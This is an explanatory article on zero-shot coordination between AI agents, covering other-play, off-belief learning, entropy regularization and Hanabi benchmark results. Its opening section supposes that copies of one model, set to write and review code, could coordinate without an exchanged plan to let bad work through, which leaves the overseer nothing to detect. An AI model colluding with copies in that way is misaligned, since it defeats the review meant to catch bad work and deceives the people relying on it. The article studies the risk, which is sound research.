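# Zero-Shot Coordination and the Risk of Collusion Between AI Agents

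## What does it mean to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner?

Zero-shot coordination means acting well together with a partner at a first meeting, when other people developed that partner and there is no prior agreement on what to do. The term comes from research on AI agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it, such as a robot on a soccer field, a player in a card game, or a language model with access to a company's files. People coordinate with strangers all the time, for example when they pass each other on a narrow pavement or stop to help at an accident. This is hard for AI agents, and they will need to do it more. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, expect AI systems to consist increasingly of agents that different parties build, with different information and privileges. Nobody can write a communication protocol in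 advance for every situation such agents will meet, or force every owner to adopt one, so the agents will have to work some things out on the spot.

The definition doesn't restrict what the partners use the skill for. Many agents are copies, meaning separate running instances of one model with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Suppose a firm sets one copy to write software and another to review it. If the two can coordinate without exchanging a plan, they can also coordinate to let bad work through. The overseer, the person or system responsible for checking what they do, would then have no exchanged plan to find. Collusion is coordination that the responsible people have forbidden, or that harms those the agents should serve. So research that makes agents better partners might also make them better at colluding. It might not, though, because it prepares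 agents for unfamiliar partners, and copies are hardly unfamiliar to each other.

### A shared task with partial information

The usual formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For example, two robots might be searching a damaged building for survivors. The *state* is everything that is true of the building at one moment, including where the robots and the survivors are. Each robot's *observation* covers only the room in front of its camera. At every step, each robot chooses an *action*. The two actions, together with some chance, determine the next state, and both robots receive the same *reward*, a number such as 1 for each survivor found. The process is decentralised because each robot chooses for itself, and partially observable because neither sees the whole building.

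A *policy* is an agent's complete rule for acting. One glance does not reveal the state, so the rule takes in the agent's whole history of observations and actions and gives a probability for each action it could take next. A joint policy π contains one policy per agent. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write its value as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward that all the agents share when they take the joint action aₜ in state sₜ. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high J by trial and error. The agents act and collect reward, and a training program adjusts their policies to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

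Because the robots share a reward, they have no conflict of interest. If both search the east wing and neither searches the west wing, they have failed to match their plans, and neither has gained by it. The model also has no players outside the team. A person who would object to what the team is doing appears, if at all, only as part of the environment or in the reward the designer wrote.

### Why a good team can fail with strangers

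The most common way to train agents for these tasks is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with the same partner policy it will have in the test, typically its own. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Hanabi Challenge* that in two-sided games of pure conflict like these, a player can take its part from any equilibrium and lose nothing. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with two small examples in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In a competitive game, an agent plans for the worst and expects a reward of 3, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent expects the human to join it in the best plan, worth 8, but the human does something else and both get 1.

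Partners can fail to coordinate even when neither makes a mistake. The philosopher David Lewis, in a 1969 book on convention, used a game that *Convention for One Thought* (2026) applies to driving. Two players each choose option A or option B, and they receive 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. If A is the left side of the road and B is the right, both options work equally well. Drivers keep right in 165 countries and territories and left in 75, and Sweden changed from left to right on a single morning in 1967. A *convention* here means one of several equally good ways of acting together, which works only if all partners follow the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts driving on the right in the United States with eating and sleeping, which everybody also does, but not by convention.

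Suppose two simulated cars learn to drive by self-play on their own road. At first they pick sides at random and crash half the time. By chance they both keep left somewhat more often than they both keep right, and the reward strengthens this habit until they always keep left and never crash. A second laboratory runs the same program from a different random start and gets two cars that always keep right. Each pair scores perfectly, but when a car from one laboratory meets a car from the other, they collide head-on. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case, in which robots learn to swerve left or right around each other and crash half the time when they meet robots from other training runs.

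Each pair of cars has learned a *private convention*, one that outsiders cannot work out from the task alone. A tourist in London can watch the traffic before driving, but a car that meets a stranger only once has no chance to observe the convention first.

Cross-play, which means testing separately trained agents together, exposes private conventions. This table shows invented numbers for the percentage of trips that two cars complete without a crash.

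| | Second car from laboratory A | Second car from laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car from laboratory A** | 98 | 6 |
| **First car from laboratory B** | 4 | 96 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 97, and the cross-play scores in the other two cells average 5. The 92-point gap measures how much the teams' success depends on having the partner they trained with. Real studies make the same comparison using a larger table, with one row and one column for each training run.

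Two runs are too few to judge by. If both laboratories' cars had happened to learn to drive on the left, the gap would have been zero, but the cars would have been no better prepared for strangers. The gap also means little without the scores, because cars that never leave the garage do equally badly with every partner and so have no gap either. Wolski and colleagues therefore discard agents that score poorly in self-play before comparing the rest.

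Researchers nearly always take their "strangers" from repeated runs of one program, whereas real strangers would come from programs that different people wrote. To see whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues also built 22 variants of one training program, with different network designs and settings, and trained eight teams with each. Eleven variants produced competent teams. Partners from the same variant averaged 4.89 points in cross-play, and partners from different variants averaged 4.85, a negligible difference. This supports testing with repeated runs of one program, though the evidence comes from one game and one training method, other-play, which itself discourages arbitrary conventions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a harsher test that pairs agents trained with different algorithms.

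The score for two copies of one model goes on the diagonal of such a table, so a low cross-play score is not evidence that copies would fail to coordinate with each other. The two cars from laboratory A, for example, coordinate perfectly with each other but badly with unfamiliar cars. Copies may still score poorly together if nobody trained the model to work with itself. Davidson and colleagues gave language models mazes to solve, and most did worse when two copies each had half of the map than when one model had both halves.

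### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Two lines of research have dealt with unfamiliar partners, and they make different assumptions about the partner. The older one began with robot soccer. In *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, Bowling and McCracken (2005) asked how a single agent could join a team it knew nothing about, whose members had their own skills, strategies and ways of coordinating. They proposed one technique that adapts to the teammates and one that predicts what they will do.

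Five years later, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, posed the problem as a challenge to the whole field and named it ad hoc teamwork. Their opening example is a cyclist who falls badly in a park. Several strangers run up, and they don't all share a language. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check the cyclist's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first aid training. The strangers all have the same goal, and the only difficulty is finding out who should do what.

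Stone and colleagues proposed a test that shaped the field by keeping the candidate's teammates fixed. The experimenter draws a team that can do the task, removes one member at random, and puts the candidate agent in the empty place. A rival candidate takes the same place in the same team, and the one with the higher total score over many tasks and teams is the better ad hoc teammate. Stone and colleagues also describe a case in which a well-informed agent takes turns with a partner that always repeats whichever action has had the best results so far. The agent can benefit from giving up some reward to show the partner a better option, because it cannot rewrite the partner.

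*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the phrase "ad hoc teamwork" had appeared in 464 publications by 2022. A common method gives the agent a list of teammate types and a probability for each. As the agent watches a teammate, it raises the probability of the types that would have acted the same way, and it chooses its own actions using the updated probabilities.

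Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They considered several independent groups building agents that will have to work together in tasks nobody can yet specify, as when self-driving cars from rival firms meet in traffic. The groups may agree on a learning method but not on the strategies it produces, so the problem is which method to choose. To test a method, each group uses it to train a complete team, keeps one agent and discards the rest, and the remaining agents play together once.

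The difference, then, is that an ad hoc teammate adapts to arbitrary partners during the interaction, while a zero-shot agent has its policy fixed beforehand and relies on every other designer having prepared for strangers too. (A fixed policy can still respond to what the partner does, if the rule says how. It just cannot go on learning.)

The right action can depend on whether an agent knows its partner, as Treutlein and colleagues show with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull a lever, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers look alike and give a reward of 1, while the tenth gives 0.9. Teams trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but which one varies from team to team. An ad hoc player paired with an agent from this population can do no better on its first pull than choose among the nine at random, for an average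 reward of about 0.11. If designers all expect their agents to meet strangers, they can have them pull the tenth lever and get 0.9 every time.

The guaranteed 0.9 depends on the partner's designer having reasoned in the same way. A player who pulls the odd lever gets nothing when paired with an ordinary self-play agent. Shared reasoning is a strong assumption to make about rival firms or people, but copies of a single model satisfy it automatically because the same process prepared them all.

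Mirsky and colleagues draw the boundary differently. They class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards, whereas ad hoc teammates may also have private goals that do not conflict with the common one. That is accurate about the rewards, but it leaves out that the two kinds of agent expect different partners, as the lever game shows.

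### Hanabi and Overcooked

Most of the experiments use one of two games. The first, Hanabi, is a cooperative card game in which two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5, which makes a deck of 50 cards. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand and uses one of eight information tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. A perfect game scores 25.

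Hanabi players have too few hint tokens to tell everyone the colour and rank of every card they need, so good players read more into a hint than it literally contains. If a teammate uses a token to point at your one red card, the card is probably playable, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners reason like this in their first game. Agents can develop much stranger codes. Hanabi is still used as a test, for example in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025).

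Overcooked is a video game about cooks in a cramped kitchen. In the simplified version that Carroll and colleagues built, two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, and both receive 20 points. Both players can see everything in the game, as *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) points out, so the difficulty is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. Suppose a soup is ready and the human, who is nearer the dishes, goes to get one, although the most efficient plan is for the human to fetch an onion for the second pot. An agent that expects the human to follow that plan also goes for a dish, and the second pot stays an onion short.

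Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained through self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but much worse with a simulated human trained on recordings of people playing. The simulated human's clumsiness explains only part of the drop, because an agent that had practised with it scored far higher. The pattern was the same but weaker in tests with real people.

The drop is steeper in Hanabi. Bard and colleagues paired ten agents from separate training runs with one another and with an agent of a second design, Rainbow. Each of the ten scored 20 or more with itself, but some scored essentially zero with every other partner. The study's scoring rule contributes to this, because teams lose lives when they misread hints, and a team that loses its third life gets 0 however many cards it has played. Independent runs of Rainbow, however, arrived at nearly the same strategy,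 mostly hinting at ranks to mean that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that Rainbow's very short memory left it few strategies to choose from, and that all its runs began learning from much the same point.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with what was then the strongest learning method for the game. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners but 2.52 with each other, because they had learned different conventions. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second. Hanabi's rules favour neither reading, because swapping the colours doesn't change the game. Six years later, self-play agents still struggle with new partners, according to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026).

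## How does other-play prevent arbitrary conventions?

Other-play changes self-play so that arbitrary conventions are useless during training and agents don't learn them. Each agent practises with a partner that follows the same policy under different labels. If a simulated car starts to favour the left, the habit causes crashes, because its partner has left and right swapped in half of the practice drives. Hu and colleagues proposed that independent designers all use this method.

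### Why a worse lever can help

Suppose all ten levers in the lever game give a reward of 1. Two strangers can only guess which lever the other will choose, so they score 0.1 on average. If one lever's reward drops to 0.9, the strangers can score 0.9 even though no reward has increased, because they can both single out that lever.

Hedging doesn't help. If each player pulls the odd lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, their average reward is

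0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

The expected payoff is 0.11 when p = 0, about 0.25 when p = ½, and 0.9 when p = 1. The odd lever would still be the best choice even if it paid only 0.12.

Hu and colleagues point out that self-play would never choose the odd lever, since partners who train together can earn more by both pulling any other lever. In 30 training runs, their self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs, while the other-play agents earned 0.9 with both.

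### Symmetries and the two objectives

A *symmetry* is a relabelling of a task's states, observations and actions that leaves the task unchanged. Write φ for a relabelling, so that φ(s) is the new name of state s, and likewise for an action a or an observation o. Then φ is a symmetry if, for all states, actions and observations,

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a)

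R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

Here P is the probability that the task moves from state s to state s′ after action a, O is the probability of an observation, and R is the reward. If a robot is in a square room with its goal in the exact centre, mirroring the room changes nothing as long as the robot's "left" and "right" commands also swap.

Φ is the set of all symmetries of a task. In the lever game, it contains the 362,880 ways of reordering the nine equal levers. The tenth lever stays in place because swapping it with another would change the rewards. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the 120 ways of reordering the five colours.

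A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If π is a policy, φ(π) does in the relabelled situation whatever π does in the original one. When φ swaps left and right, for example, it turns "keep left" into "keep right". The two training objectives are then

Self-play: maximise J(π₁, π₂)

Other-play: maximise E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, J is the average total reward when they play together, and E_φ is the average over all symmetries in Φ, each equally likely. Take a team that always pulls the third lever. Its self-play value is 1, but a randomly relabelled partner pulls each of the nine equal levers equally often, so its other-play value is 1/9. A team that pulls the odd lever gets 0.9 under both objectives, because no symmetry moves that lever.

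A policy *respects* the symmetries, or is equivariant, if φ(π) = π for every φ in Φ. Such a policy can still use the labels. For example, a Hanabi player that respects the colour symmetries can play a red card because the team needs red next, as long as it would play a blue card if the team needed blue.

### Why both designers should choose other-play

A *learning rule* is a procedure that turns a description of a task into a policy. Two designers may agree on a rule, but their descriptions share no labels, so one designer's third lever may be the other's seventh. Hu and colleagues prove that other-play is the best rule for them to share.

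- Relabelling both policies in the same way changes nothing, so J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂). If both drivers swap left and right, they still pass each other safely.
- Combining every symmetry in Φ with one fixed symmetry gives back the same set in a different order, so the average over Φ stays the same.

Together these give

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ] = E_φ₁,φ₂ [ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) ]

The left side of the equation is the score that other-play maximises, in which only the partner's labels change. The right side is the score when each agent's labels change independently, which is the situation the designers actually face. Without shared labels, a learning rule cannot favour π over φ(π), so each designer in effect gets a random relabelling. Whatever learning rule the designers share, their expected score equals the right side for some pair of policies, and other-play picks the pair with the highest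 score.

A designer also cannot gain by being the only one to change learning rules, because the new policy and the partner's existing one would form a pair that other-play had already compared with the winning pair. Hu and colleagues call this a meta-equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium between learning rules rather than between moves in a game.

### Training on relabelled tasks

To implement other-play, the training program draws a random symmetry for each agent at the start of each game and uses it to translate everything that agent observes and does. The rest of the program stays the same, so a designer can add other-play to nearly any self-play method. Hu and colleagues compare this randomization to showing a vision system pictures from many camera angles so that it stops depending on the angle.

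Suppose that in one game of Hanabi the first agent sees the true colours, while red and blue are swapped for the second. When the first agent hints at red cards, the second sees a hint at blue ones. The program shuffles the colours again for the next game. In the self-play code, a hint at the fifth colour told the partner to discard its first card. With other-play, the partner sees that hint as each of the five colours equally often, so it cannot learn to read it as a signal to discard, and reward stops strengthening the habit. The partner can still learn that the hinted cards share a colour, so uses of the hint that rely on this survive.

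### What other-play achieved in Hanabi

In 2020 Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random starts. In two of the methods, the agent also had to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. These are the average scores out of 25.

| Training method | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
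|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered the teams' scores with their own partners and raised their scores with partners they had not trained with by nearly 13 points. But the prediction task alone raised scores with unfamiliar partners by more, although it involves no symmetries. Much of the difficulty of playing Hanabi with unfamiliar partners must therefore come from something other than arbitrary choices between colours.

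The agents with the simplest networks worked almost perfectly with one another, but the more complex ones again developed different strategies. One of the more complex agents used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code still works when the colours are shuffled, so other-play doesn't prevent it, even though an observer who knew only the rules of Hanabi couldn't guess it.

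Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and without knowing anything about either. Two people played each deck, one with each bot. Teams with the other-play bot averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. Teams with the self-play bot averaged 9.15 and lost all their lives in 85%. (Here teams kept the points they had scored before losing.) The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3.

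This was a small test, and other-play may not have been the only difference between the bots, because the self-play bot was a downloaded model from earlier work. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random start, but it did badly with people. Success across repeated runs of one program is therefore weak evidence of success with humans.

### When several policies are equally good

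Treutlein and colleagues formalized the designers' problem as a game in which each designer trains on a private copy of the task with shuffled labels, and the agents then meet in the original task. They found a gap in the proof by Hu and colleagues, who had assumed that only a single policy and its relabellings achieve the highest other-play score. If two quite different policies share the highest score, the designers may end up with different ones.

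Other-play can still learn incompatible strategies in different runs, as it does in a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. They can only guess in the first round, so they average 0 there. If they match, they can both repeat that lever or both switch to the other one. Either plan makes sense whatever the levers are called, and either is worth 0.5 overall, because the players have a one in two chance of matching in the first round and then gain 1 in the second. If one player repeats and the other switches, they fail in the second round whenever they matched in the first, which is worth −0.5 overall. Treutlein and colleagues ran other-play 320 times. It learned to repeat in 51% of the runs and to switch in 49%, and agents from different runs averaged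 −0.03 when paired.

With ten levers the tie disappears, because a player who switched would have nine levers to choose from and no way to agree on one with the partner. Repeating is therefore the only good plan.

Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by having the designers share a ranking of policies. Each designer trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one that ranks highest. To produce the ranking, a neural network with random but fixed weights scored records of play without using the labels. The average score in the two-lever game rose to 0.14 with two candidate policies per designer, 0.48 with four, and the maximum of 0.50 with eight. Other-play with such a tie-break is provably optimal in the formal game.

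They were not satisfied with this solution, because a random ranking that everybody must share is itself an arbitrary convention. Of the 20 random rankings they tried, only 4 favoured repeating, which they consider the reasonable plan. They concluded that the formal game did not capture the purpose of zero-shot coordination, and that designers should be free to share general ideas, such as a preference for simple plans, but not code, settings or random seeds. They admit that the line between a general idea and a detail is vague.

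Treutlein and colleagues' second example shows that breaking ties by ranking the best policies isn't always enough. Two players try to match in the first two rounds, and the first player alone has an unrelated extra task in a third round. If they fail to match at first, it helps if exactly one of them switches. The extra task makes the players distinguishable, so the policies that do best under other-play use it to decide who switches. A stranger would have no reason to make the same choice. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have both players pick at random, but a tie-break can only choose among the policies that do best under other-play, and none of those do this.

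*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a game in which nothing stands out. Two players must pick the same one of five cards, but the colours and positions are shuffled separately for each player. Other-play stops the agents from always picking green but gives them no other way to agree. The paper's method, MATE, gives each agent a map of where its partner's network is focusing, and the agents have seven steps to settle on a card before they choose. MATE did better with unfamiliar partners than the other methods in this game and in two more complex ones. However, both agents need the extra channel, and the training program still needs the symmetries to translate one agent's map into the other's view.

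### Building the symmetries into the network

Other-play only encourages agents to respect the symmetries. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, guarantee it by changing how the agent computes its actions. For Hanabi, they take the current situation and recolour it in several ways. The network gives its action probabilities for each version, and the program translates these back into the original colours and averages them. In symbols, if ψ is the network and x is what the agent has observed,

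S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹( ψ( g(x) ) )

G is the set of recolourings, |G| is its size, g is one recolouring and g⁻¹ reverses it. Recolouring x only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the averaged policy respects every symmetry in G. This works only if combining any two recolourings in G gives another one in G.

Running the network for all 120 recolourings would take a lot of computation, so Muglich and colleagues used sets of 5 and 10. Agents that had both trained with the 10 recolourings and averaged over them scored 16.08 with partners they had not trained with. The original other-play agents, which had trained with all 120, scored 15.32. The difference is about as large as its statistical uncertainty.

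Averaging also works on trained agents without retraining. Averaging over the 10 recolourings raised the other-play agents' score from 15.32 to 16.48, which shows that training had not fully taught them to respect the symmetries. The self-play agents improved only from 2.52 to 3.61. If a network follows a different code for each colour, averaging the codes produces something close to random play. Even after averaging, the other-play agents scored more than 7 points below what they scored with their own partners. Treutlein and colleagues had suggested that ties between incompatible strategies might explain such a gap. The small gain from averaging fits that explanation, although 10 recolourings are too few to settle it.

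### Learning the symmetries

Other-play needs a list of the task's symmetries, as do averaging and MATE. A person can write this list for a card game, but the symmetries of a company's computer network or a busy junction may be unknown. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) therefore search for useful relabellings by trial and error. They also loosen the definition of a symmetry, so that a relabelling may change the task as long as it turns each of the best self-play policies into another that scores equally well.

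A two-step game illustrates the difference. The players receive a reward of 1 immediately if both choose the first action, or one step later if both choose the second. Swapping the two actions changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not a symmetry of the task. But both plans earn the same total reward, and separately trained teams may settle on different ones, so an agent should still prepare for a partner that has settled on the other plan.

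To find such relabellings, each designer trains several self-play teams and freezes their policies. A learning program then adjusts a relabelling until the relabelled policies score as highly as possible. The frozen policies must occasionally take poor actions, because otherwise the relabelling could do anything in situations that good play never reaches. The designer then trains a new agent with other-play, using the learned relabellings in place of the true symmetries.

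In Hanabi, each designer kept the best 11 relabellings. Their agents averaged 21.64 with agents from other designers, compared with 8.61 for other-play with all 120 true colour symmetries and 4.02 for plain self-play. This supports the broader definition, since the learned relabellings can protect against conventions that have nothing to do with colour. (The figure of 8.61 is lower than the 15.32 of 2020 because the underlying training method was different.)

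The result in a newer version of Overcooked is less impressive. The average score with strangers rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the score with training partners fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap narrowed mainly because the agents had become much worse at the game. The method also fails in the two-lever, two-round game, where no relabelling of actions and observations turns repeating into switching. It also depends heavily on which self-play policies the search starts from.

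### Rewarding randomness during training

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a much simpler approach that needs no list of symmetries, known or learned. Many training programs already give agents a small bonus for *entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

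Entropy = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

The bonus keeps agents exploring, and a coefficient α sets its size. Forkel and colleagues made α much larger than usual.

Where self-play would strengthen an accidental early preference, the entropy bonus pushes the other way, towards even probabilities. Take the driving game, in which a match pays 1. If x is the probability of keeping left, training can only settle where

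log( x / (1 − x) ) = (2x − 1) / α

When α is below 0.5, this equation has one solution that favours left and another that favours right, so separate runs can end up on different sides. When α is above 0.5, the only solution is x = ½, and every run ends up there.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same joint policy wherever it starts, and this policy respects all the symmetries. The proof applies to an idealised learner that stores a separate probability for every possible history and follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered learning in finite steps from noisy estimates, but the researchers found an error in that part and now present it as a conjecture.

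An agent that keeps acting half at random is of little use, so Forkel and colleagues make it always take its most probable action once training ends. This worked very well in Hanabi. In the table, the low setting is α = 0.01 and the high setting is α = 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. "Own" is the score with training partners, and "strangers" is the score with agents from other training runs.

| Players | Own, low α | Strangers, low α | Own, high α | Strangers, high α |
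|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A different network design raised the five-player score with unfamiliar partners to 23.59. The two-player score also beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a form of off-belief learning, a more specialised method. So in this game, a standard program with one number changed scored higher than purpose-built algorithms developed over years.

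However, the method is sensitive to other settings, including one that controls how much the program relies on its own estimates of future reward rather than on rewards the agents have received. With α fixed at 0.05, the two-player score with strangers was 24.48 when this setting was 0.9, but 7.94 when it was 0.5 and the program relied more on its estimates. If those estimates happen to favour one colour, they can reintroduce an arbitrary convention. Two firms that agreed only to "use high entropy" might therefore still build incompatible agents.

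The method also cannot find the best policy in some tasks. In one small game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess and take 1 point. Alice and Bob could agree on a code for the light and earn 10, but half of all strangers would use the opposite code. Showing the animal earns 7 with anyone who guesses sensibly, and high-entropy training finds this solution. If showing the animal uses up 8 points instead of 3, it is still the best plan and earns 2, but agents trained above the threshold end the game at once and take 1. Because Bob still guesses partly at random during training, Alice cannot rely on him to name an animal he can see, so she learns not to give up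 8 points to show it.

The problem is worse in the card game Yokai, where the gap between agents' performance with training partners and with strangers closes only when α is so high that the agents no longer learn to play properly.

The lever game is also a problem. Forkel and colleagues analyse a smaller version with three options, in which matching on either of the first two earns 3 and matching on the third earns 2. Strangers should choose the third and earn 2. Above the threshold, however, both agents learn to favour the first two equally and earn 1.5 on average. The same reasoning applies to the version with ten levers. When a partner pulls levers almost at random, pulling any of the nine equal levers earns about 0.10 on average, and pulling the odd one earns about 0.09. The agent therefore learns to prefer the nine and earns 0.11 with a stranger, whereas an other-play agent would earn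 0.9.

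## What other methods prepare agents for unfamiliar partners?

Other-play stops agents from learning codes that depend on labels, but it doesn't stop codes such as "a hint about any colour means play your fifth card". Researchers have also tried to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners by restricting what an agent may infer from its partner's actions, training it with many different partners, or having it work out during play what kind of partner it has.

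### Taking a partner's actions at face value

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that trains agents to make the best use of *grounded* information without assuming any convention. Information is grounded if it holds whatever the partner's policy is. For example, if a Hanabi player's partner points out a green card, the card's colour is grounded. But the player can't conclude that the card is also playable unless the partner uses colour hints to signal playable cards.

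In self-play, an agent learns to interpret its partner's past actions in the light of the partner's actual policy, and this is how an arbitrary signal acquires a meaning. An off-belief agent interprets those actions as if a fixed reference policy, π₀, had produced them. It still plans for a competent partner, because it assumes that from now on everyone will follow the new policy, π₁. The update is

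Q(a | τ) = E[ R(s, a) + V(π₁) ], with the true history drawn from B₀(τ)

π₁(a | τ) = exp( Q(a | τ) / T ) / Σ_b exp( Q(b | τ) / T )

Here τ is everything the agent has observed and done so far. B₀(τ) gives the probability of each possible true history, given τ, if all players had followed π₀. R is the immediate reward, and V(π₁) is the reward still to come if all players follow π₁. The smaller T is, the more reliably the agent takes the action with the highest Q.

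π₀ usually acts at random. A random player doesn't choose its hints for a reason, so they carry only the information the rules assign to them.

The cat-and-dog game that Forkel and colleagues used is a variant of one from this work. In the original, Alice shows Bob the animal by removing a barrier, which costs 5 points instead of 3, and Bob gets 0.5 points instead of 1 for ending the game without a guess. Alice can still use the light for free or end the game for 1 point, and a guess still earns or loses 10. Off-belief learning solves the game from the end backwards:

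- Suppose Bob sees only that the light is on. A random Alice would have turned it on equally often for either animal, so he gives each a probability of ½. Naming one is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, and he ends the game for 0.5.
- Suppose Bob sees the animal. He names it and earns 10.
- Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it.

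The result is a guaranteed score of 5 with any partner that names an animal it can see. Self-play teams rely on a code for the light, which scores either +10 or −10 with an unfamiliar partner.

Working backwards also explains why separate training runs should agree. At each step, the choice depends only on π₀, the rules and the later choices already calculated, so the random start has no influence. Hu and colleagues prove that two designers who use the same π₀ and T get the same policy, but the proof requires players to move in turn. In the driving game both cars choose at once, so neither has a past action to interpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. If a designer pretends that one car chooses first, unseen by the other, the second car treats the first as random and has no reason to prefer either side, so both pick at random and crash half the time.

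An agent that considers only the literal content of a hint misses a lot of information. Designers can therefore repeat the procedure with π₁ as the new reference policy. The resulting level-2 agent assumes its partner's past actions came from a player that avoids bad moves and shares useful facts, which is a fairly safe assumption about most partners. Each further level adds one more step of this reasoning.

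Hanabi has far too many histories for an exact calculation, so a neural network estimates the player's own cards as if the partner had followed π₀, and the training program plays a few moves forward from the estimated position. This requires a simulator that can be set to any position. Small errors also build up, and in the cat-and-dog game the higher levels began to differ between runs despite the proof.

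### Reasoning one level above the partner

K-level reasoning is an older idea from research on how people behave in games. A level-1 agent learns the best response to a random partner, a level-2 agent the best response to level 1, and so on. Unlike off-belief learning, it has the agent expect its partner to stay at the lower level in future as well. This rules out some sensible plans. In the cat-and-dog game, for example, a random Bob who can see the animal still names the wrong one a third of the time and ends the game another third. Removing the barrier for him is worth (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 − 5, or about −4.8, so a level-1 Alice ends the game for 1 point. Hu and colleagues tried a close relative of the method, in which each level responds to a mixture of all lower levels. Its agents never learned to remove the barrier, and at higher levels they learned incompatible light codes instead.

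When Hu and colleagues developed other-play in 2020, they also tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi, but agents from separate runs scored poorly together. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) traced the failure to training the levels one after another. The level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs, because it had learned the quirks of one unchanging partner. When all levels trained at the same time, each agent's partner kept changing, and the averages rose to 23.47 with the training partner and 23.16 with partners from other runs. Cui and colleagues then added another agent that trains with all the levels at once.

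The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi from these two studies. Clone Bot is a network that imitates people, trained on 208,974 games from an online board game site.

| Method | With itself | With other runs | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
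| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| K-level, all at once, with added agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

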